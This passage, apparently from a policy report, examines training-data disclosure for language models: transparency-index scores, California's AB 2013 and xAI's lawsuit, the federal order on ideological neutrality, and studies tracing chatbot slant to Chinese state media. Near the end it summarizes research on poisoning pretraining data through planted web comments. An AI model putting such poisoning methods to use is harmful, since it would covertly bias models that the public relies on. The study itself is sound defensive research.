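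A company's total score depends partly on how much work it puts into the reporting process. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Companies that are already open may be more willing to take part, but some answers became public only when a company included them in its report.

### The indicators on training data

Twenty indicators concern training data. The table lists the 12 on data acquisition and the five on data properties. The other three are about processing, such as filtering.

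| Indicators | What the company must disclose | Value for finding slant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition methods | Which kinds of source it used | Low |
| Public datasets | The five largest | Fairly high, because outsiders can examine them |
| Crawling | The crawler's name and how websites can opt out | None |
| Usage data (2 indicators) | The five products that supplied the most user data, and how users learn of it | Low |
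| Licensed data (2) | The five largest suppliers, and how it pays them | High for the names, none for the payment |
| New human-generated data (3) | The five largest sources, the instructions to workers, and their pay, location and protections | High for instructions and location |
| Synthetic data (2) | The five main models that generated it, and why | High for the models' names |
| Data size | The amount for each modality | Low without shares |
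| Language composition | Each language's share | High for international disputes |
| Domain composition | Each subject's share | Moderate |
| External data access | An outside body that can see the data | High if that body looks for slant |
| Data replicability | Where to get all the public and third-party data | High |

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives the test for each indicator alongside IBM's answer. For licensed data, the researchers ask for "the top-5 sources (by volume) of licensed data acquired for building the model", where a source is the entity from which the developer acquired the data. For domain composition, they ask "what is the composition of domains covered in the data?" Domains here are subjects or kinds of site, such as news or social media, not web addresses. To earn the point, a company must give each domain's share to one significant figure, and saying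 it trained on "internet data" is too broad.

In most respects, full answers to these questions would give an auditor more information than a completed EU summary. The EU's form requires only a ticked box for licensed data, and it does not require the share of data in each language or subject, or the countries where data workers live. The main exception is websites, because no indicator in the 2025 edition specifically requires a list of them. An earlier indicator, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*, required companies to give some description of the people who created their data and, for text scraped from the web, to list the general sources by URL or domain.

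### Scores in 2025

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. The table separates the two main groups of data indicators from the totals.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 0 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 | Researchers |
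| Google | 41 | 4 | 0 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 0 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 1 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |

Data properties was the lowest-scoring group in the index, at 15% on average, and data acquisition scored only 31%. Only IBM named the suppliers of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

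A company's total score is a poor guide to how much it discloses about its data. Anthropic's total is 15 points higher than Meta's, but Meta got five of the 17 points in these two groups and Anthropic got three. OpenAI got 35 points overall but only one of the 17, for naming its crawler and explaining how websites can block it.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing data sources. That can't be the whole explanation, since IBM got every point. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google cited the risk of data poisoning, in which attackers plant text where they expect a model to learn from it. That risk is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of small websites, but a weaker one to publishing each language's share of the data.

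The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) got about five times as many points for data and other inputs as the rest. The researchers think business customers put more pressure on companies because these customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. They think consumers are less able to use facts about data when they choose a model, and the experiments with ordinary users also suggest this.

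### Why the average fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It then fell to just under 41, but much of that drop has causes other than companies becoming more secretive.

The average score fell between the 2024 and 2025 editions partly because the researchers scored different companies. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, from 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged more than 60, and the four newcomers scored between 14 and 32. Changes among the nine also varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

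Another cause is that the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 are new. Several are stricter, because the researchers decided they had been giving points for useless answers. A company could once earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". To earn it now, the company must list the abilities it worked on in post-training. A company could therefore lose points without withholding anything it used to publish.

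The data indicators are especially hard to compare between years because the researchers regrouped them. The safest evidence comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for data and other inputs, but the researchers had also switched from assessing one of its open models to assessing a closed one.

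### What earns a point

Writer came second overall in the index. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* gives it seven of 12 points for data acquisition, although it did not name any dataset, website or outside supplier. It got two of the points for stating that it does not train on customers' data. It got another for saying that it didn't know the pay, location or protections of the people who produced data for it, because the rules award the point to any company that admits this. It also got the point for its source of synthetic data by mentioning "an internally developed model" without naming it.

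These answers may all be honest, and it is useful to know that a company has not asked about its data workers. But in these two groups, only the share of each language would help an auditor much. English made up 82%, Spanish 5.3%, and three other languages had smaller shares.

A sufficient answer can differ only slightly from an insufficient one. The company Writer got a point for saying that it used public internet data, licensed data and synthetic data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for saying that it used public internet data, data from partners, and data from users or human trainers, because the scorers found the methods unclear. Neither answer would help a reader judge slant.

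IBM's answers are far more informative. It named four suppliers of licensed data and five models that had generated synthetic data, including two from Mistral and one from Microsoft, all of which an auditor could test for a shared slant. It also disclosed that its filters kept text in only 12 languages, which do not include Russian or Ukrainian, so an auditor could infer that the model learned about the war in Ukraine almost entirely from texts in English and other foreign languages. The EU summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic don't support an inference that specific.

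Even so, a company can get a perfect score for data and still leave a lot undisclosed. IBM reported that news and politics made up 10% of its data, but didn't name the outlets. One of its licensed suppliers is Webhose, which sells content collected from the web, so an auditor learns the name of the intermediary but not the original publishers. IBM also counted documents before it chose how often to use each kind in training. If a company with the same mix used its news documents twice as often as everything else, news would make up 18% of what the model learned from, but the published figure would still be 10%.

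IBM was also the only company to get the point for describing its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. The rules require companies to say where people can get the public and third-party data, but not to release or describe datasets they made themselves. IBM's data includes some of these, so outsiders could not rebuild the whole collection.

The scorers compare each answer with the notes without seeing the training data, and nobody checks whether the answers are true. IBM was the only company that named an outside body with access to its data, the audit firm Schellman. Schellman was assessing whether IBM met an international standard for managing AI, and that kind of audit does not look for slant in the data.

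### High scores and missing EU summaries

IBM and Writer rank first and second in the index, and both signed the Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Yet several of their models are on AI Accountability Lab's preliminary list of models that should have an EU summary and apparently don't. The models scored in the index were out by May 2025 and don't need a summary until August 2027, so the list must concern other models. It could also contain mistakes, since the lab has found that summaries are easy to miss.

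If the list is right, secrecy is an unlikely explanation in IBM's case. The researchers matched their categories of data to those in the EU's template, so IBM could copy much of a summary from the answers it has already published. It would still have to name the websites it crawled itself, which the index doesn't require and which IBM entered only as "IBM-crawled datasets".

Some companies have disclosed information in their EU summaries that they did not give the index. Mistral got no points for data in the index but has since published an EU summary, which the Dublin lab graded C. OpenAI gave the researchers no information about the source of its synthetic data, but its EU summaries name the earlier models that generated some of it. Under the law, companies have disclosed a little information that publicity had not persuaded them to release. The index researchers obtained more from a few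 willing companies, because they could ask for information that the Commission had decided not to require.

Wan and colleagues expected the EU's rule to raise training data scores starting with the 2026 edition. That edition does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. At the end of July, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still presented the December 2025 results as the latest.

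### Criticism and influence

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models along with their training data, objected to the first edition in October 2023. It argued that many of the questions concerned running a commercial product, which put groups that only publish their models at a disadvantage. For example, a research group may have no usage statistics or process for handling complaints, even if anyone can download and search its data.

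The 2025 edition covers only companies, on the grounds that nonprofit and academic developers work differently. This avoids an unfair comparison but leaves out some of the developers that disclose the most about their data, such as the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss AI Initiative. IBM's score of 95 is therefore the highest in the index, but its practices are not necessarily the best available.

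Readers might also worry about the researchers' ties to the companies they score. The Stanford center that runs the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. The researchers disclose these ties and state that the partnerships did not affect the results. They also publish every answer with its score and the reason for it, so readers can check whether they favored IBM.

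There is fairly good evidence that the index has led companies to disclose more. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to write their own reports, each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of it first appeared in those reports, so the companies probably would not have published it then without the request. However, the new information was mostly about data workers (several companies said they used none), computing power and usage policies, and included little about whose writing the models were trained on.

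The effect may also be limited to companies that want to stand out. Five of the best-known developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. An auditor checking for slant would mostly want to examine these companies' models, because so many people use them. But together the five got 15 of the 85 points available for data acquisition and properties.

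## American rules: California's training data law and federal purchasing guidance

The transparency index can embarrass companies that don't disclose their training data, but it can't force them to disclose it. California has tried to do so since 1 January 2026, when Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect. Anyone who offers the public in California a generative AI system (one that produces content such as text, images or audio) must post a summary of the data used to train it. The law firm Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) cites a legislative analysis that describes the bill's aim as helping consumers compare systems and evaluate their confidence in them. This is close to trust calibration, which is not among the European Commission's aims for the EU summary.

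### Twelve items

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to free and paid systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022. It exempts only systems for security and integrity, flying aircraft, and national defense. The law defines training to include fine-tuning, so developers must also account for post-training data. The table lists the 12 required items beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

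| What the developer must state | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points (a range is enough) | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
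| Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Some may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Partners provide access to some of it |
| Whether it includes personal information | It may |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | It may |
| Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | It uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
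| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still collecting |
| When the developer first used the data | 2021 |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

The law doesn't mention bias, slant or viewpoint, but full answers to some of these items would help an auditor. Naming the "sources or owners" would reveal which publisher supplied a licensed archive, and a provider that had filtered out political material would have to disclose the change and its purpose. The EU template requires neither disclosure. But California's law doesn't require shares, a domain list or the names of the models that generated synthetic data.

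The law also doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators adopted that phrase in place of a stricter requirement, a "description of each dataset". The firm doubts that one summary of all the datasets fits the law's purpose, and asks whether a developer could comply with a list of sources that doesn't show who supplied which dataset.

### What the companies posted

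OpenAI's answers fill five short paragraphs and cover all its systems together, so a reader can't tell whether two of its models learned from different data. The phrase "publicly available data" would apply equally to a model trained on country A's state news agency and one trained on its neighbor's. The dates are also hard to use, because OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a start date for crawling that is five years earlier.

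The law firm Goodwin compared this posting with Anthropic's in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic's is longer and goes through the items in order, but neither company identifies any dataset. Goodwin expected other developers to use the two postings to judge what they could safely leave general. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is no more specific about its sources, describing them as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

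Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's answers may not meet the law's minimum requirements. Anthropic puts the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens", though it later reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone in its EU summary for Claude Opus 5. For the dates of collection, it refers readers to its system cards (the documents that accompany each model), but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. On aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answers that its data may include such information to the extent that its sources do, which would be true of any data. Johnston also thinks the company left out the books it had bought and scanned.

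A detection program classified Anthropic's whole document as AI-generated. Johnston takes this as a reason to doubt that the company investigated its own data before posting. If it did not investigate, it also missed the benefit that defenders of datasheets expect from filling in a form. Still, Johnston suggests that Anthropic's posting may be the best among its peers.

These postings list only categories of data, so they appear to disclose sources but don't help readers judge a model's slant. The law sets no penalty of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. Enforcement could settle how specific the summaries must be, though a lawsuit may first determine whether California can require them.

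### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI contends that forced disclosure of its trade secrets would be such a taking. It also argues that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law is too vague to follow. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit.

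On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's bid to block California's training data law. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports that he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its own was. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

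The ruling on speech bears more directly on trust. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reproduces it at length. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing among products. California therefore had to meet only an intermediate test, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. (xAI wanted strict scrutiny, under which the interest must be compelling and the law tightly fitted to it.)

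xAI had argued that California was trying to influence the viewpoints of its models by targeting their data. It cited a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but the judge pointed out that this came from a labor federation that supported the bill. He saw nothing in the law that would censor a model. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models whose data they consider politically biased, and in his view consumers are entitled to do that. His main example was a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it.

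The example is sensible, but the postings wouldn't help that consumer. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether its training data includes medical journals or health forums.

xAI also doubted that its trade secrets would be of any value to consumers. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make a useful evaluation from facts about datasets. He left the matter open, though, because evidence later in the case might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. The experiments with ordinary users, most of whom missed obvious skews in training data, are the kind of evidence xAI could bring.

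On vagueness, Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is not perfectly clear by itself but thought the 12 items made up for it. He added that xAI called the term "dataset" undefined in its complaint but used it with ease throughout.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its brief, filed in May, called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. According to Popular AI, xAI maintains that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answers that the law calls only for high-level descriptions, that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, and that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from.

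California's first two answers fit the postings much better than its third. A summary as general as OpenAI's gives competitors almost nothing, but it also doesn't help anyone trace a bias. If the state required enough detail to make its third answer true, xAI's trade secret argument would be stronger.

MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarizes a brief supporting California from AI researchers and two AI policy and safety organizations. They argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. This claim is too strong for slant, because auditors can test a model's outputs for slant without knowing its training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief's argument that transparency laws help users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

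The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over, but developers must still post summaries. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could endanger disclosure laws across the country.

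### The federal order on "woke AI"

The federal government addresses slant directly, but only in the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order allows agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles.

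The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

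The last condition allows a vendor to sell a model with a viewpoint if the vendor makes that viewpoint visible. Vendors can do this by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or "other relevant documentation". That phrase could include a statement of training sources, but the order doesn't mention one.

The rule about deliberate judgments also fits poorly with slant that nobody intended. If a model favors country A because the state agency's articles happened to dominate the training text about the dispute, the developer has not intentionally encoded a judgment. The truth-seeking principle might still apply if the model gets facts wrong, but it applies less clearly if the model only presents one side's case better.

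### What agencies must request

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to turn the order into instructions and took three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, is dated 11 December 2025. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Whenever agencies invite offers for a language model, they must request four things from the vendor:

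- an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product;
- "model, system, and/or data cards";
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough.

OMB's guidance does not list training sources as a separate item. A data card could include them, but the "and/or" wording lets a vendor supply a model card instead, and OMB notes that vendors rarely produce all three kinds of card. These cards often summarize the training process, so an agency may receive a paragraph about data sources, but it isn't guaranteed one.

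An agency can request more if its planned use calls for it, as with a chatbot that serves the public. OMB suggests asking about system prompts, content filters, changes made by resellers, changes made to comply with another government's rules, and steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy. It also suggests asking for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor might ask its model to defend each party's tax plan and compare the answers. Even this longer list has no item for datasets or websites.

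The memorandum lets agencies decide whether to ask vendors for measurements of political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* made it sound stricter, reporting that vendors had to measure and disclose this bias.

If a model turns out to be slanted, the vendor first gets a chance to correct it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the executive order the vendor then pays the cost of taking the model out of service. To allow for termination, OMB tells agencies to write the transparency requirements into contracts as material conditions of eligibility and payment. Neither the order nor OMB's guidance sets a threshold for slant or a standard test for measuring it.

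The rules apply to new contracts, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there too. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give employees a way to report violations. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. No agency appears to have publicly reported how it applies the rules or ended a contract because a model was slanted, so it is unclear whether agencies request the optional evidence.

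Merve Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness, because a vendor can choose questions on which its model does well. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* objects to the order's purpose. It contrasts the order with President Biden's, which warned that AI could worsen discrimination, and asks whether Trump's policy is an invitation to discriminate. The White House defends the order by saying the government is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

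### Sources without slant, slant without sources

Suppose the model that favors country A is sold in California and to federal agencies. Its provider could tell Californians that it was trained on publicly available data, which would give them no reason to suspect a bias. A federal agency that requested bias tests might find the bias, but only if the vendor had tested the model on the border dispute. A vendor selling to American agencies would be more likely to test it on American politics.

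A list of sources would tell the agency which other tests to request. OMB's optional question about foreign training would not replace that list, because the question concerns the country where the vendor trained the model, not the origin of the texts. A provider that trained the model entirely in Texas would have no foreign training to report, no matter how many of the agency's articles it had used.

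The federal approach has two advantages over California's. Its optional questions cover instructions, filters and later modifications, which a statement of training sources leaves out. The information also goes to buyers who can refuse the product, which many ordinary users can't do. But OMB doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive, so outside auditors may never see it.

Federal officials also have to decide what counts as ideological, and the order's examples of bias are all complaints that conservatives make. An agency under a different president could use the same wording to call different answers ideological. Facts about sources depend less on who is in office, and people who disagree about which models are biased could use the same list of sources. OMB could combine the two approaches by requiring the data card, but unless it also required a level of detail, a vendor could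 send the paragraphs it had already posted for California.

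## Tracing political slant to its sources

An auditor can use a list of training sources to choose tests only if sources predict slant. The fullest evidence on this comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six linked studies published in *Nature* in May. The studies examined whether a government that controls its country's press also slants foreign companies' chatbots, which it does not regulate. China was the main case because its government writes some newspaper articles, and researchers can recognize the scripts.

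The six studies provide different kinds of evidence, and only some of them can show that one thing caused another.

| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open dataset | Searched training data for text the Chinese state had written or selected | Direct observation of the data, but not of any answers |
| Memorized phrases | Asked commercial models to complete phrases typical of that text | Indirect sign that the models had learned from it |
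| Extra training | Trained an open model further on that text | Causal, for that model |
| Two languages | Put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Causal for the effect of language, but not for the reason behind it |
| Real questions | Repeated the language test with questions that people had asked | The same |
| 37 countries | Compared models' answers with each country's press freedom | Correlational |

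### State text in the training data

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of text that they knew the Chinese state had shaped, which they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as following a central government script. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping's political thought.

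They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open dataset made from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches. One judged that 86% involved copying, either between the two texts or from a third, and the other judged that 95% did.

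About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the dataset. By comparison, only 0.13% matched when the researchers searched for text from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way. As with the news agency in the invented datasheet, the share was much higher in text about politics. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched, depending on the name, while documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

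Most of the matched documents are web pages with some overlapping passages, often among unrelated material, rather than reprints. Some of the overlap probably comes from standard official wording that many writers repeat, so the 1.64% measures how far the state's language has spread, not how many state articles are in the dataset. The researchers captured only some of the ways the Chinese government influences the press, so the true share of state-influenced text is probably higher.

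Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorized it. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced a near copy of the rest. Three GPT models and two Claude models did this for between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as for the other phrases. The state phrases had more possible endings in ordinary Chinese web text than the other phrases did, so the results can't be explained by the state phrases being easier to guess.

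Models can reproduce only a small part of what they have read, so these rates are strong evidence that the companies' training data contained the phrases. They don't show how much state text the data included or whether it changed any answers. An auditor could still use the same method to check for a source that a provider has not disclosed.

### From the training data to the answers

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of three copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news articles and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same post-training in English.

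The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer of a Llama 2 model without the extra pretraining. A result of 50% would mean no effect. After only 6,400 examples from scripted articles, the answers were more favorable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. After 64,000 examples, the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy. The version trained on scripted news answered that it was a democracy, not an autocracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was an autocratic state.

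The versions of the model differed only in the extra text they were trained on, so that text caused the differences in their slant. Ordinary Chinese web pages made the model somewhat friendlier to China, but scripted news had a larger effect, which means the use of Chinese alone doesn't fully explain the shift.

Commercial models may react less strongly to the state's articles, because the Llama versions were trained on them last and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect was weaker when they did the post-training in Chinese instead of English. The main pattern appeared again when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

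The extra pretraining influenced answers most in Chinese and in languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should also be more favorable to China when people ask in Chinese. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each question was asked in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

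With a language model as the judge, the larger models had wider gaps (68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, both from 2024). Several models' answers in Chinese were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea. An auditor who tested only questions about China would miss this.

The gap remained when the researchers used real questions that people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In their sample of political requests from Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slant in the answers could therefore end up in documents whose readers don't know that a chatbot wrote them.

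The language tests show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but not why. Chinese writing that is independent of the government may also be more favorable to China than English writing, and a provider's post-training may work differently in each language. To find the cause, someone would have to train a commercial model without the state's text and compare it with the original. The researchers acknowledge that they could not do this.

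Finally, they looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They asked four commercial models about each country in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable to its government the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with those in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

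This pattern is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern did not appear when they asked about China or the United States in the same 37 languages, so these languages do not simply produce more favorable answers about every government. The pattern mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English. They concede that no single study is decisive and argue that state control of the media best explains all six. That seems a fair reading, although nobody knows how large the effect is in any commercial model.

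The audits of commercial models took place between late 2023 and early 2025. In 2026, Waight and colleagues repeated the tests of memorized phrases and the comparisons across languages and countries on current models. The new models completed the state's phrases much more often than the old ones. All of them still answered more favorably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The researchers did not repeat the training experiment, so the new results add only to the correlational evidence.

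The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China of nine current models in both languages tested. Some of its English answers contained official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". An audit that only compares a model's answers in two languages can miss slant that is equal in both, so auditors also need to compare models with each other.

### What a list of websites would have revealed

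Suppose a provider trains a model on CulturaX and publishes the name of every website in it, which is more than any law requires. An auditor who wants to know whether the model learned from Chinese state media looks for government sites and news outlets. Only about 12% of the 3.1 million documents that matched state-coordinated media came from a known site of either kind, so the auditor could recognize about 370,000 of them by website name. The other 2.7 million would be on sites that look unrelated to the state.

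This estimate is rough because it extrapolates the 12% to all 3.1 million documents, including those Waight and colleagues had to leave out, whose web addresses were missing or faulty. They also consider it a likely lower bound, because their list of 3,383 news sites may have gaps. Even if the true share were twice as high, about three quarters of the matched documents would still be on other sites.

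Learning a few more site names would not fix the auditor's problem either. The ten websites with the most matches included outlets owned by the Communist Party and the State Council, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together, the ten sites had about 21,000 matched documents, less than 1% of the total. The rest were spread thinly over a huge number of pages.

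The list would also point to many documents that did not match. About 14.5 million documents, or 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the dataset, came from known government or news sites. Only about one in 40 of these matched, though many of the others could be state news missing from the researchers' two collections.

A list of websites could therefore falsely reassure an auditor. If the provider had removed every known Chinese government and news site before training, its list would include no state media sites, but 88% of the matched documents would still be in the data. An auditor who doesn't find country A's news agency on a domain list can't conclude that the model never learned the agency's version of the border dispute, because other sites may have copied it.

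In practice, the auditor would know even less, because the EU's public summary does not have to name the websites inside Common Crawl or give the share of the text in Chinese.

Outsiders can also add text to websites they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that comments on ordinary web pages can survive crawling and filtering and end up in pretraining data. A domain list would name the site that hosts the comments but not who wrote them. In tests with small models, text that favored one company over a competitor made the models lean the same way. Post-training on other data weakened the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in larger ones. This kind of influence may fade more in commercial models, which are far larger still, but nobody has tested that.

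Waight and colleagues found the state's text because they had a large sample of it and could search the dataset for the same wording. They needed the documents themselves, not just a list of websites.

### When sources do predict slant

A list of websites is a better guide to whether training data leans left or right overall. Ceron and colleagues classified 94 of the most visited American news sites by whether they published more left-leaning or right-leaning articles. Among the documents from these sites in Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 84.6% came from left-leaning outlets. The share was 85.9% for RefinedWeb, the dataset behind Falcon 2. An auditor with a list of websites and each site's share of the data would have found a tilt in the same direction as the researchers did by classifying the documents themselves.

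But 74 of the 94 sites were counted as left-leaning. A dataset with the same number of articles from each site would have 79% of its articles from left-leaning sites, so much of the tilt comes from how the outlets were classified. The 94 sites also supplied only about 1.3% of the Olmo 3 data, so the auditor would be judging the politics of the whole dataset from a very small part of it.

The researchers also gave the models statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and calculated how much each model supported eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. They calculated how much the documents in each dataset supported the same policies. The models mostly supported the policies that their training documents supported, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

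Ceron and colleagues point out that the correlation does not prove that the data caused the models' views. The correlation also may not depend on each model's own data. The four pretraining datasets they studied matched each other even more closely, at 0.96 on average, although they came from three model families with no datasets in common. One model's views would probably match another model's data almost as well. An auditor who knew only that a model had learned from English web pages could have made much the same prediction, so a list of sources would hardly help explain why one model is further left than another.

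The Chinese case is different because one institution supplied much of the text about one subject. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and largely confined to one country. A smaller test on national vaccination schedules suggested that public health agencies can influence models in a similar way.

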